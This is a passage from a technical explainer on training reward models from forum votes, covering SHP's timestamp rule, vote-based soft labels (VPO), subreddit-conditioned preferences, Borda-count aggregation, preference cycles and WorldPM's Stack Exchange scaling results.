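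The size of this bias depends on how much the text reveals about posting order. Late comments could be longer, correct earlier ones or mention what others have written, while early ones may be hasty. A researcher could measure this by training a model to guess from the text alone which of two comments came first. If the model did no better than chance, the bias would be negligible.

Because SHP includes the time between the comments, researchers can also restrict it to pairs posted within a few minutes of each other. Both commenters probably wrote without seeing the other's comment, so their texts should contain few signs of which came first. Adding back the close pairs that the earlier comment won would remove the selection altogether, but early comments would keep a small advantage.

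### Biases that remain

A later comment may be better because its author read the earlier ones and could correct a mistake, combine two suggestions or answer a follow-up question. If the later comment is more helpful, the label is right, but it rewards the last contribution to a joint effort. It may also reward text that makes sense only next to the other comments, which a chatbot's user will never see.

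Herding at first favors the earlier comment, which usually has a higher score and a better place on the page when the later one appears. If the later comment still overtakes it, that is a good sign that readers prefer it. Once ahead, however, the later comment gains the same advantages, so its final lead exaggerates the difference between the two. When comments are posted seconds apart, neither starts at a disadvantage, and a lucky first upvote like those in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment could help decide the winner.

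Stanford acknowledges that the labels may differ from what independent voters would choose, and thanks Greg Stoddard, whose estimates of article quality appear above, for pointing this out. It warns that a model trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the current score.

The rule also depends on the later comment having had no more readers than the earlier one. Display order can make this untrue, because a reader may see a late comment near the top and never reach an older one further down. Links from outside can have the same effect. In the invented thread, suppose the newsletter had sent 10,000 readers to answer C, and C had earned only 1.5 net votes per 100 readers. C would have 150 votes to A's 100 and would win under the rule, although A earned 2 per 100.

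### Training on SHP

FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters, predicts the preferred comment in 72 to 73 per cent of SHP's test pairs, according to Stanford. Accuracy ranges from 65 to 80 per cent in individual subreddits. The posts in the test set do not appear in the training set, so this accuracy can't come from memorized threads.

Stanford gives no result for a simple baseline such as always choosing the longer comment, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point improvement over guessing reflects helpfulness and how much reflects length or signs that a comment was posted late.

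Stanford NLP also released two reward models, both trained on SHP and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers. The smaller one, *SteamSHP-Large*, has 780 million parameters and averages 72.0 per cent accuracy, against 72.8 per cent for a version about four times its size, so extra capacity evidently helps little. Label noise may be one reason, since no model can predict votes that were decided by chance.

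The smaller model's results vary a lot by subject:

| Subreddit | Accuracy of SteamSHP-Large | Test pairs in SHP |
|---|---|---|
| asksocialscience | 82.3% | 188 |
| legaladvice | 79.6% | 1,011 |
| askphysics | 78.9% | 587 |
| askhistorians | 74.8% | 164 |
| askscience | 69.3% | 977 |
| askbaking | 66.6% | 1,544 |

Stanford NLP left out pairs that were too long for the model, so it tested slightly fewer than the last column shows. The figures for social science and history are uncertain by at least 5 points because the samples are small. The 13-point gap between legal advice and baking is too large to be explained by sampling error. Readers may agree more about what makes a legal answer useful, or legal answers may differ more in ways that show in the text.

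Unlike the reward models described so far, these models read the post and both responses, then produce the letter A or B. To score a single response, a developer enters it as A, leaves B empty and takes the probability of the letter A as the reward. Comparing two responses by these separate scores is only about half a percentage point less accurate than entering them together. Since almost any text beats an empty one, most scores lie between 0.8 and 1.0, and Stanford NLP suggests normalising them. In PPO, rewards that vary so little could hardly overcome the usual penalty and change a language model, as with Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's regression reward.

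In one published example of the model's preferences, someone has received 50 pounds of limes by mistake and wants to use them up. Response A suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and response B is "Lime marmalade lol". The model chooses B. Marmalade does use up a lot of limes, but the response gives no instructions, and Reddit users might well vote for it.

### Fewer pairs with larger leads

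The Stanford researchers recommend training on less data. In one experiment with the cooking community, they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs from each post. This improved accuracy on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, with no real downside for the other test pairs. The same filtering, together with a limit on length, reduced SteamSHP-Large's training set from 392,000 examples to 125,000.

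Luck or extra exposure is less likely to produce a large ratio between two scores than a small one, and unlike DialogRPT's fixed gap of 20 votes, a ratio adapts to the size of the thread. If a comment has 26 per cent more readers than another of equal quality, a threshold of 2 will usually exclude the pair, however many votes they have. But a ratio is a poor guide when scores are low. On Reddit, scores of 2 and 4 meet the threshold with only 1 and 3 net votes from other users, while scores of 200 and 390 narrowly miss it.

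The limit of five pairs reduces repetition. A post with 50 comments, the most that Stanford collected, has 1,225 possible pairs, and each comment can appear in 49 of them. The timestamp rule removes many of these pairs, but without the limit a model could still memorise a few popular threads and the comments that win there. For the same reason, Stanford advises against making many training passes through the data.

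The experiment changed both things at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. The cap is easier to justify, because Wang and colleagues later found that pairs with small vote gaps were about as useful for training as pairs with large ones. A researcher could also keep every pair and use the ratio to express how certain the label is.

### Other communities and other judges

A model trained on one subreddit, such as cooking, performs poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars, so Stanford advises developers to train on the subject they care about. Votes in a cooking forum reflect both knowledge of cooking and a general sense of what is helpful, and only the general sense should carry over to other subjects. Transfer looked better in later experiments with far more data. Askell and colleagues had already found that forum votes could help with quite different tasks, but only after further training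 on examples from those tasks.

The preferred comment also may not be the more accurate one. Most comments cite no sources, and readers often vote on subjects they came to learn about. Stanford names askhistorians as an exception because its moderators are strict and expect citations, but that subreddit supplies less than 1 per cent of the pairs. SHP is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harmful text, since the researchers chose well-moderated communities where such text is rare. The voters are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

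Researchers still use both the data and the reward models. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained language models on SHP pairs about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, then used SteamSHP-Large to judge whether the models' answers had improved. SteamSHP-Large was itself trained on the same kind of votes, selected by the same timestamp rule. If jokes or answers that sound like late comments win too often in SHP, a language model can learn to produce them in training and score higher for it in the test. The judge also picks the comment that readers preferred in only 67 per cent of baking pairs and 68 per cent of philosophy pairs.

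## What a pairwise label leaves out

SHP uses a timestamp rule to filter its pairs, but each pair's label records only that the later comment scored higher. In one SHP thread, someone who had cut the sugar in a cheesecake almost by half asked why recipes use so much. A comment about how sugar balances rich ingredients scored 101. Two comments from people who also cut the sugar, for nearly the same reason, scored 15 and 14, and a pastry chef's comment about sweet Brazilian recipes scored 9. A pair with scores of 101 and 9 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 15 and 14.

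The label keeps the order of two answers within a thread, and it doesn't depend on how busy the thread was. In another SHP thread, a comment about why shower water feels different on the head and the body scored 6,018, about sixty times the cheesecake answer's score. That doesn't make it sixty times as good, and a reward model trained on pairs never has to compare the two scores. But the label omits how clear the win was and who cast the votes, and researchers have tried to restore both.

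### From vote counts to a probability

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced the label "A wins" with an estimated probability that people prefer A. VPO stands for vote-based preference optimisation. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a random reader prefers the first answer to the second. Before looking at any votes, VPO assumes that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution, with a density proportional to

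$$\theta^{c-1}(1-\theta)^{c-1}$$

Both exponents are the same because the order of the answers is arbitrary. With $c=1$, every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Now suppose that each vote is an independent choice between the two answers. The probability of $v_1$ votes for the first and $v_2$ for the second is then proportional to $\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}$. Multiplying this by the density above gives

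$$\theta^{v_1+c-1}(1-\theta)^{v_2+c-1}$$

which is another beta distribution. Its mean is VPO's estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. The formula in effect adds $c$ imaginary votes to each answer's count, which pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few real votes.

The estimate enters the loss as a soft label, meaning a target between 0 and 1 instead of a certain win. If $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the loss is

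$$L=-\hat\theta\log\sigma(d)-(1-\hat\theta)\log\sigma(-d)$$

An ordinary pairwise label is the special case $\hat\theta=1$, which leaves only the first term. The gradient with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-\hat\theta$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the soft label. That happens at

$$d=\log\frac{\hat\theta}{1-\hat\theta}=\log\frac{v_1+c}{v_2+c}$$

With $c=1$, three pairs from the cheesecake thread give these values:

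| Votes | Ordinary label | Calculation | Soft label | Best reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 : 9 | 1 | 102 ÷ 112 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 : 9 | 1 | 15 ÷ 25 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 : 14 | 1 | 16 ÷ 31 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The last column shows what the soft label adds. A reward of $\log(v+1)$ for each answer would meet every target in a thread, so the method amounts to regression on log-scaled scores, except that each thread can have its own zero point. Askell and colleagues also took the logarithm of $1+v$, but their pairwise labels discarded the size of the difference. The soft label keeps it without bringing back the problem of busy threads. In the invented thread about repeated list entries, answer A's 100 votes against B's 40 give a soft label of 0.711, and ten times as many votes for each would give 0.714.

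### Results on SHP

Soft labels also limit the lead $d$, regardless of how informative the votes are. With an ordinary label of 1, the gradient is $\sigma(d)-1$, which never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the lead. In DPO, where the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a wider lead means a language model further from its starting point. Any label below 1 prevents the lead from growing indefinitely, even if the label is the same for every pair, as in constant label smoothing.

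Cho and colleagues compared the methods on two language models, LLaMA 7B and Pythia 2.8B. After ordinary fine-tuning, they trained each model on SHP with at most five pairs per post. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers from before and after this preference training, on 360 questions from SHP and 805 general instructions from AlpacaFarm. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Method | LLaMA, SHP | LLaMA, AlpacaFarm | Pythia, SHP | Pythia, AlpacaFarm |
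|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 55.9 ± 1.5 |
| DPO, every label 0.9 | 42.3 ± 2.2 | 35.0 ± 1.5 | 49.5 ± 2.1 | 51.6 ± 1.5 |
| DPO, every label 0.7 | 48.4 ± 2.2 | 52.1 ± 1.6 | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.5 |
| DPO, labels from votes | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 55.4 ± 1.6 | 53.4 ± 2.1 | 57.1 ± 1.5 |

LLaMA improved from 32.7 to 55.4 per cent on AlpacaFarm, but most of that gain didn't require the vote counts. A constant label of 0.7 reached 52.1 per cent without them, which accounts for 19.5 of the 22.8 points. Plain DPO had made the model much worse than it was before, and most of the gain came from preventing that damage. The remaining 3.3 points are about one and a half times the combined error, so they could be chance.

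Results from a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), support this reading. IPO already sets a finite target for the lead, and adding votes to it left LLaMA's win rate on AlpacaFarm almost unchanged, at 51.7 against 51.9 per cent.

The results for Pythia support using the votes somewhat more strongly. Constant smoothing lowered its win rate on AlpacaFarm, while labels from votes did not, so the votes may help determine how much smoothing each pair needs. However, labels from votes improved the win rate by only about 1 point over plain DPO.

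Even these error bars are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as one would expect from the choice of prompts alone, without any variation between training runs. When Cho and colleagues changed $c$ from 1 to 0.3, Pythia's win rate on AlpacaFarm fell from 57.1 to 49.1 per cent. Yet the label for a 101-to-9 vote only went from 0.911 to 0.916, and the label for a 14-to-9 vote from 0.600 to 0.606. An 8-point drop from such a small change in the labels suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The team also chose $c=1$ because it did best on AlpacaFarm, the same benchmark they then used to compare VPO with other methods.

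Length also complicates the comparison. In SHP, preferred comments with a large vote gap were about 15 per cent longer than those with a small gap, and the models trained on vote-based labels wrote longer answers. GPT-4 judges tend to favour longer answers, so the evaluation also includes win rates adjusted for length. After adjustment, no method raised LLaMA's win rate above 50 per cent on either set of prompts. The vote-based version of DPO got 49.6 per cent on AlpacaFarm, compared with 45.2 per cent for a constant label of 0.7.

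### Two net scores are not a ballot

VPO's formula treats scores of 15 and 14 as if 29 people had compared the two answers and each had chosen one. That assumption fits a labelling project in which several workers judge the same pair, but a Reddit reader can upvote both comments or vote on one without reading the other.

Suppose 100 readers see two answers. All of them upvote the first, and 50 also upvote the second. The formula gives 101 ÷ 152, or 0.66. But the 50 readers who upvoted both could prefer either one, so the same vote totals are possible whether 50 per cent of readers prefer the first answer, 100 per cent do, or any share in between.

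Net scores also hide disagreement. Ten upvotes and no downvotes give the same score as 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes. The formula also fails for negative scores. With scores of −3 and −8 and $c=1$, it gives the less disliked answer only a 0.22 probability of being preferred (−2 ÷ −9). SHP avoids this only because it excludes comments with scores below 2.

The votes are not independent either, because voters see earlier votes. In an extreme case, two equally good answers start with one vote each, and every new voter chooses between them with probabilities equal to their current shares of the votes. This process, called a Pólya urn, makes every final split equally likely. After 110 new votes, a split at least as uneven as 101 to 9 would occur 18 per cent of the time, whereas with independent votes it would practically never happen. The herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured was much weaker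 than this, but it also tends to make soft labels too confident.

Unequal exposure does more harm. In the invented thread, the formula gives A a 71 per cent chance of beating B and a 94 per cent chance of beating C, although readers approved of C most often and A least often. It assigns the highest confidence to A and C, the pair with the most unequal exposure. An ordinary label would also be wrong about this pair, but would not give it more confidence than the others. Vote-based labels therefore depend even more than ordinary labels on a filter for posting time, such as SHP's.

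Finally, the soft label doesn't show how certain the preference is, because it leaves out the number of votes. Votes of 14 to 9 and of 1,400 to 933 both give 0.60. Even if the votes were independent, there would be a 15 per cent chance in the first case that most readers prefer the other answer, and almost no chance in the second. A researcher could preserve this difference by giving the second pair more weight in training.

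The formula may still be useful when its interpretation is wrong, because the method only needs a number that grows with the strength of the preference. Cho and colleagues also applied it to ratings from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to answers in the UltraFeedback data set. They treated 2 to the power of each rating as a number of votes, and Pythia's win rate on prompts from that data set rose from 50.1 per cent with DPO to 57.4 per cent with their method.

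### How many people, and how much they care

Even a perfect estimate of $\theta$ would measure how many readers prefer an answer, not how much the choice matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. One is between two texts that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, and the other is between accurate and dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same reward gap.

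A pairwise label records which of two answers a person prefers, but not how much the prompt matters to them. This omission can lead a developer to choose the wrong language model. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two people can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because they attach different importance to the prompts. Their pairwise labels are identical, so any method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both people, and one of them will get the model they consider worse.

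Whitfill and Slocum addressed this by asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements and used the amounts in place of wins in a version of DPO. On new pairs, the resulting model favoured the preferred response about as often as one trained with ordinary DPO (51.6 against 51.1 per cent). When they weighted the pairs by the amounts, its lead was larger (56.7 against 52.8 per cent). It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, as one would expect if it had learned to give up small improvements for large ones.

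Votes don't measure how much each reader valued an answer, because upvoting takes almost no effort and every upvote counts the same. An upvote from a reader whom the answer saved from a serious mistake adds one point, the same as an upvote from a reader who smiled at a joke.

A vote lead might still be a rough sign of strength if researchers compared leads only where they mean about the same thing. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, built a training method on this idea. It sorts comparisons by some sign of strength within similar groups, such as all the judgements of one annotator, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. The team tested several signs on MultiPref, a data set in which four people judged every pair:

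- Agreement among the four people raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry training.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance.
- The time that annotators took to answer was not useful.

VPO assumes that vote counts reflect agreement among people who judged the same pair, so the 3-point gain shows what genuine ballots could offer. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a control with random strength rankings. These improved accuracy on new MultiPref pairs but not on RewardBench 2, so part of the benefit came from the changed loss rather than the strength information. Cho and colleagues don't report a similar control with shuffled vote counts, which would be the cleanest way to measure what the votes contribute. That contribution might be small, since Wang and colleagues found that the size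 of the vote gap matters little.

### Adding the name of the community

A vote total also doesn't show who voted. One community could prefer the first of two answers and another community the second, so a data set that combines their votes without naming the communities can seem to contradict itself. Kumar, Park and colleagues studied this in *COMPO* (2024) with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They chose five subjects on which related communities might disagree, such as politics, where the group includes both AskALiberal and Conservative. They used SHP's timestamp rule and required the winner to have at least twice the loser's score.

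The researchers first trained two versions of a reward model based on Llama 2 7B. One received only the question and the answer, while the other also received the name of the subreddit. They then trained language models with DPO, again with and without the name. GPT-4 judged which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in that subreddit.

| Subject | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | Test pairs | Win rate of language model with name over one without |
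|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 4,263 | 55.6% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 714 | 62.3% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 6,005 | 56.7% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 18,412 | 55.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 6,431 | 59.7% |

The name improved the reward model's accuracy most on gender and sexuality, by 1.2 points. That gain is unlikely to be chance, since it was measured on over 18,000 test pairs. The 1.1-point gain on history amounts to about eight more correct pairs out of 714, which is weak evidence that the name helps. The name made almost no difference in science and finance.

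One reason for the small gains is that the question often reveals the community. A classifier that read only the question identified every post from the dentistry subreddit and about 96 per cent of those from the childfree subreddit. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the subreddit's name was less likely to improve a generated answer when the classifier could already identify the subreddit. A model without names can therefore learn some differences between communities, and the reward accuracies measure only what the name adds to the question.

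The gains in generated answers look larger, but their size is uncertain. In history, the DPO model with names beat the one without in 62.3 per cent of comparisons. Yet against a third model, which was given the names but had no preference training, the model with names won 64.8 per cent of the time and the one without won 65.4 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two systems with the same record against a third should each win about half of the comparisons between them. The same discrepancy appears in all five subjects. GPT-4 may have judged answers on different qualities depending on which ones it compared.

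A test with wrong subreddit names is more convincing because it used the same trained model throughout. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the subreddit's name with a random one from the same subject, the resulting answers won only 41.2 per cent of comparisons in politics and 47.8 per cent in finance, with the other subjects in between. The model had evidently learned something specific to each community, most of all in politics.

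Human judges also favoured the model with names, by 46.5 to 37.1 per cent, with the rest ties. Three people judged each of 239 questions from eight subreddits, predicting which answer would get more upvotes. The largest gap was in Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 per cent, but only 29 questions came from there. Results for the history subreddits were mixed, unlike GPT-4's verdict. Most of the judges did not use the communities daily, and agreement among the judges was modest.

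A subreddit's name doesn't distinguish between its members, because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each subreddit as if all its members agreed, and they warn that tailored models could reinforce echo chambers. Extra context doesn't always help. Scott and Roberts later found that subreddit metadata did harm in KARMA.

### Pooled pairs and the Borda count

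What does a reward model learn when it can't tell the communities apart? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other answers:

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

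Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels in which $a$ beats $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a network that can give each answer any reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to each answer's reward is zero, so the answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's reward, so answers with higher Borda counts get higher rewards.

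Suppose two communities vote on the same three answers to a question. The larger community supplies 60 per cent of the pairs, and its votes rank the answers A, B, C. The smaller one supplies 40 per cent and ranks them B, C, A. A researcher combines the pairs and removes the communities' names.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
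| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons, but B has the higher average. If A's reward is set at 0, Bradley–Terry training gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The reward model then predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although B won only 40 per cent of their comparisons. More data of the same kind won't correct this. A model given the communities' names could rank A first for the larger community and B first for the smaller.

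B might be a sensible compromise, since neither community ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours such broadly acceptable answers, and that critics object that this helps bland answers beat distinctive ones. But the result also depends on which answers are in the thread. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. Near-duplicates can change the result in the same way, and forum threads contain many, such as the two comments in the cheesecake thread about cutting the sugar.

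The number of pairs of each kind also matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of rewards fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, with more weight on comparisons that appear more often. If most of the pairs in the example compared A with B, A would come out ahead. In Kumar and colleagues' data on gender and sexuality, the childfree subreddit supplies 113,874 training pairs and the feminism subreddit 1,249. Training on the combined data would give the childfree subreddit about 91 times as much weight as the feminism subreddit, only because it produced more usable pairs.

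Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the larger community pushed B below C with downvotes, its ranking would become A, C, B. The averages would then be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A would win.

Forum data is also pooled at an earlier stage, because each community's label comes from vote totals that combine its members' opinions. A community that splits 51 to 49 can therefore produce the same label as one that agrees completely. A researcher who merged the two communities' labels by majority before training would get a third outcome. Halpern and colleagues explain that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of the others they beat. Answer A would then come first, because it beats both of the others by a majority.

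None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Pairwise training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need it. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

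Their own method at least shows where people disagree. It predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, and the range is wider where labels conflict for reasons that the text doesn't show. They tested it on comparisons made by paid workers, mixing labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The text explained 53 per cent of the variation in reward for the mixed labels, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for the two kinds separately. Judging answers by the low end of the range also made the model less likely to prefer harmful ones. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred that answer 25.1 per cent of the time, and the best version of the new method did so 13.4 per cent of the time. The same method could show a researcher which forum answers divide their readers, even without community names.

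According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two answers can't reveal hidden types of annotator, and researchers need rankings of at least three answers. A thread's ranking doesn't meet this need because it combines many people's votes and isn't any one person's. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many times the same user must compare the same options before a platform can rank them by average benefit. Public vote totals contain no repeated comparisons by an identifiable user.

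### Cycles and bad answers

Pooled preferences can form a cycle. For example, three equally large communities might rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three communities then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. Bradley–Terry training gives all three answers the same reward, so the model predicts a tie in every comparison.

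*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for this problem. For each pair, the test takes the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins, then adds these values around the circle. A single reward per answer can fit the comparisons only if every such sum is zero. In the example, each step has odds of 2 to 1, so the sum is 3 × 0.693, or about 2.08.

Labels from a single thread always pass the test. VPO's log odds are $\log(v_1+1)-\log(v_2+1)$ when $c=1$, so each answer's term is added once and subtracted once, and the sum is always zero. If the readers' preferences formed a cycle, the site lost that information when it reduced them to one total per answer. Passing the test also doesn't make the labels sound. According to the same study, a systematic preference for familiar formats fits a single reward perfectly. An advantage in exposure that multiplies an answer's votes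 would fit too.

Some reward models can represent preference cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which assigns each answer a list of numbers instead of one and computes the preference between two answers from their lists. This could help with pairs pooled from several communities, but a single thread would have no cycles for it to learn.

A pairwise label also can't record that both answers are bad. Scores of −3 and −8 give the same label as scores of 300 and 200. Soft labels have the same problem because they too reflect only the difference between two answers. The judges in Kumar and colleagues' study could mark either answer as gibberish, but still had to say which would get more upvotes or declare a tie. On average, they marked as gibberish 14.2 per cent of the answers from the model with names and 18.8 per cent of those from the other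 model.

A yes/no label based on a threshold can record that both answers failed, but it brings back the influence of the question's popularity.

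## Fifteen million Stack Exchange pairs in WorldPM

Wang and colleagues kept the plain pairwise label and collected far more pairs, rather than using soft labels or community names to try to get more information out of each pair. Their reward model, WorldPM ("world preference modelling"), came out in May 2025 from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. They wanted to know whether reward models improve with scale as predictably as language models do. A language model's loss tends to follow a power law, so each doubling of the training data multiplies the loss by about the same factor, slightly below 1.

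### How the team made the pairs

WorldPM drew two answers to each Stack Exchange question at random and labeled the one with the higher net score as the winner, even if it led by a single vote. Acceptance counted as one extra vote. Most questions had only one answer and yielded no pair, but the site still supplied about 15 million pairs, or roughly 30 billion tokens. Training used each pair once.

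Wang and colleagues describe their method as consistent with Askell and colleagues' binary approach, but the loss they give is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which compares the two answers directly. Askell and colleagues had found that binarised pairs worked better.

The WorldPM paper describes no control for posting time. Its rule therefore keeps all three misleading pairs from the invented thread about repeated list entries. The SHP rule and DialogRPT's one-hour limit would drop those pairs. WorldPM's test results can't show how much harm such pairs do, because the test answers come mostly from language models and have no posting order. A direct check would be to train a second model on pairs matched by posting time and compare it with the first.

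Many of the labels are still sensible. In one published pair, the question is whether every continuous function from the rationals to the rationals extends to a continuous function on the reals. The winner, with 16 votes, gives a counterexample, while the loser, with 6 votes, begins "Yes, it's possible" and then adds a condition that not every such function meets.

### Stack Exchange against Reddit and Quora

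The team chose Stack Exchange after a trial. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, including Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and measured how often each model picked the better of two answers in five benchmarks:

- PPE-Human holds choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers.
- PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction following.
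- RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, with human checks.
- RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes flawed answers designed to mislead a reward model.
- RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety, and its chat answers contain inserted factual errors.

| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, maths board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, an existing reward model |
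|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange beat those trained on the other two forums on all five benchmarks, by more than 10 points on RMB. It also beat ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, on two of the five. The Reddit model predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices only slightly better than guessing, which fits Stanford's warning that models trained on Reddit votes transfer poorly.

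Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's stronger results to its strict moderation. To test whether noisy labels explained Quora's weaker results, they kept only the pairs that an existing 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model ranked in the same order as the votes. Filtering raised the Quora model's score from 69.0 to 85.4 on RewardBench and from 66.1 to 76.1 on RMB. It barely changed the Stack Exchange results, apart from a 2-point gain on PPE-Objective.

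This is weak evidence that Quora's votes are noisier, because the filter adds information of its own. Even if Quora users had voted at random, the filter would keep only the pairs whose winner the Qwen model preferred. The new reward model would then learn the Qwen model's preferences, which already do well on the benchmarks. The stronger evidence for Stack Exchange is that its pairs did so well without a filter.

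The team also trained on Stack Exchange pairs in which the Qwen model disagreed with the votes. Where the disagreement was strongest, the resulting model scored 15.8 per cent on RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would have raised the score to 84.2. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that these votes express genuine preferences rather than noise, and they left such pairs in WorldPM's training data. But random votes would have given a similar result here too, because pairs selected for contradicting the Qwen model teach the opposite of its preferences, whatever produced the votes.

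### What the maths board can teach

Reward models trained only on the maths board did about as well as those trained on all of Stack Exchange, even on conversations unrelated to maths. Training on Stack Overflow alone gave similar results, as did training on a mixture of the 170 or so smaller boards. WorldPM concludes that human preferences don't depend on the subject.

Some of the transfer from the maths board may have another cause. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the reward models mentioned earlier, which learn to recognise a web passage's real continuation without any votes. The passages came from maths pages, but the training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a harder successor to RewardBench by up to 16.1 points in maths and 5.4 in safety. Maths text without any preferences can therefore improve scores on unrelated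 subjects, perhaps by training the model to detect whether an answer fits its prompt.

Votes probably add something beyond this. Fan and colleagues' best model scored 73.8 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for the model trained on the maths board. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, but Fan and colleagues' model trained on only 11 million tokens. At WorldPM's average of about 2,000 tokens per pair, 800,000 pairs contain roughly 145 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

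### Small and large vote gaps

If luck and posting time decide many close votes, pairs with large vote gaps should make better training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs into four groups by the difference between the two scores and training on each group separately. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

| Vote gap | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
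|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

WorldPM concludes that the size of the vote gap doesn't matter. The average score supports this, varying by only 1 point, but two of the benchmarks show clear trends in opposite directions. RewardBench rises from 79.9 to about 85 once the gap exceeds 2 votes, while RM-Bench falls with each increase in the gap, from 75.2 to 71.1. Changing which boards supplied the pairs had smaller effects, at most 2.4 points on RewardBench and 2.7 on RM-Bench. The paper reports one result per group, so some of the pattern could be chance.

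It is unclear why larger gaps would hurt on RM-Bench. Large gaps occur mostly on popular questions, where an answer's time online and position on the page can add more to its lead. The questions also differ, since obscure ones rarely get enough votes for a gap of 11.

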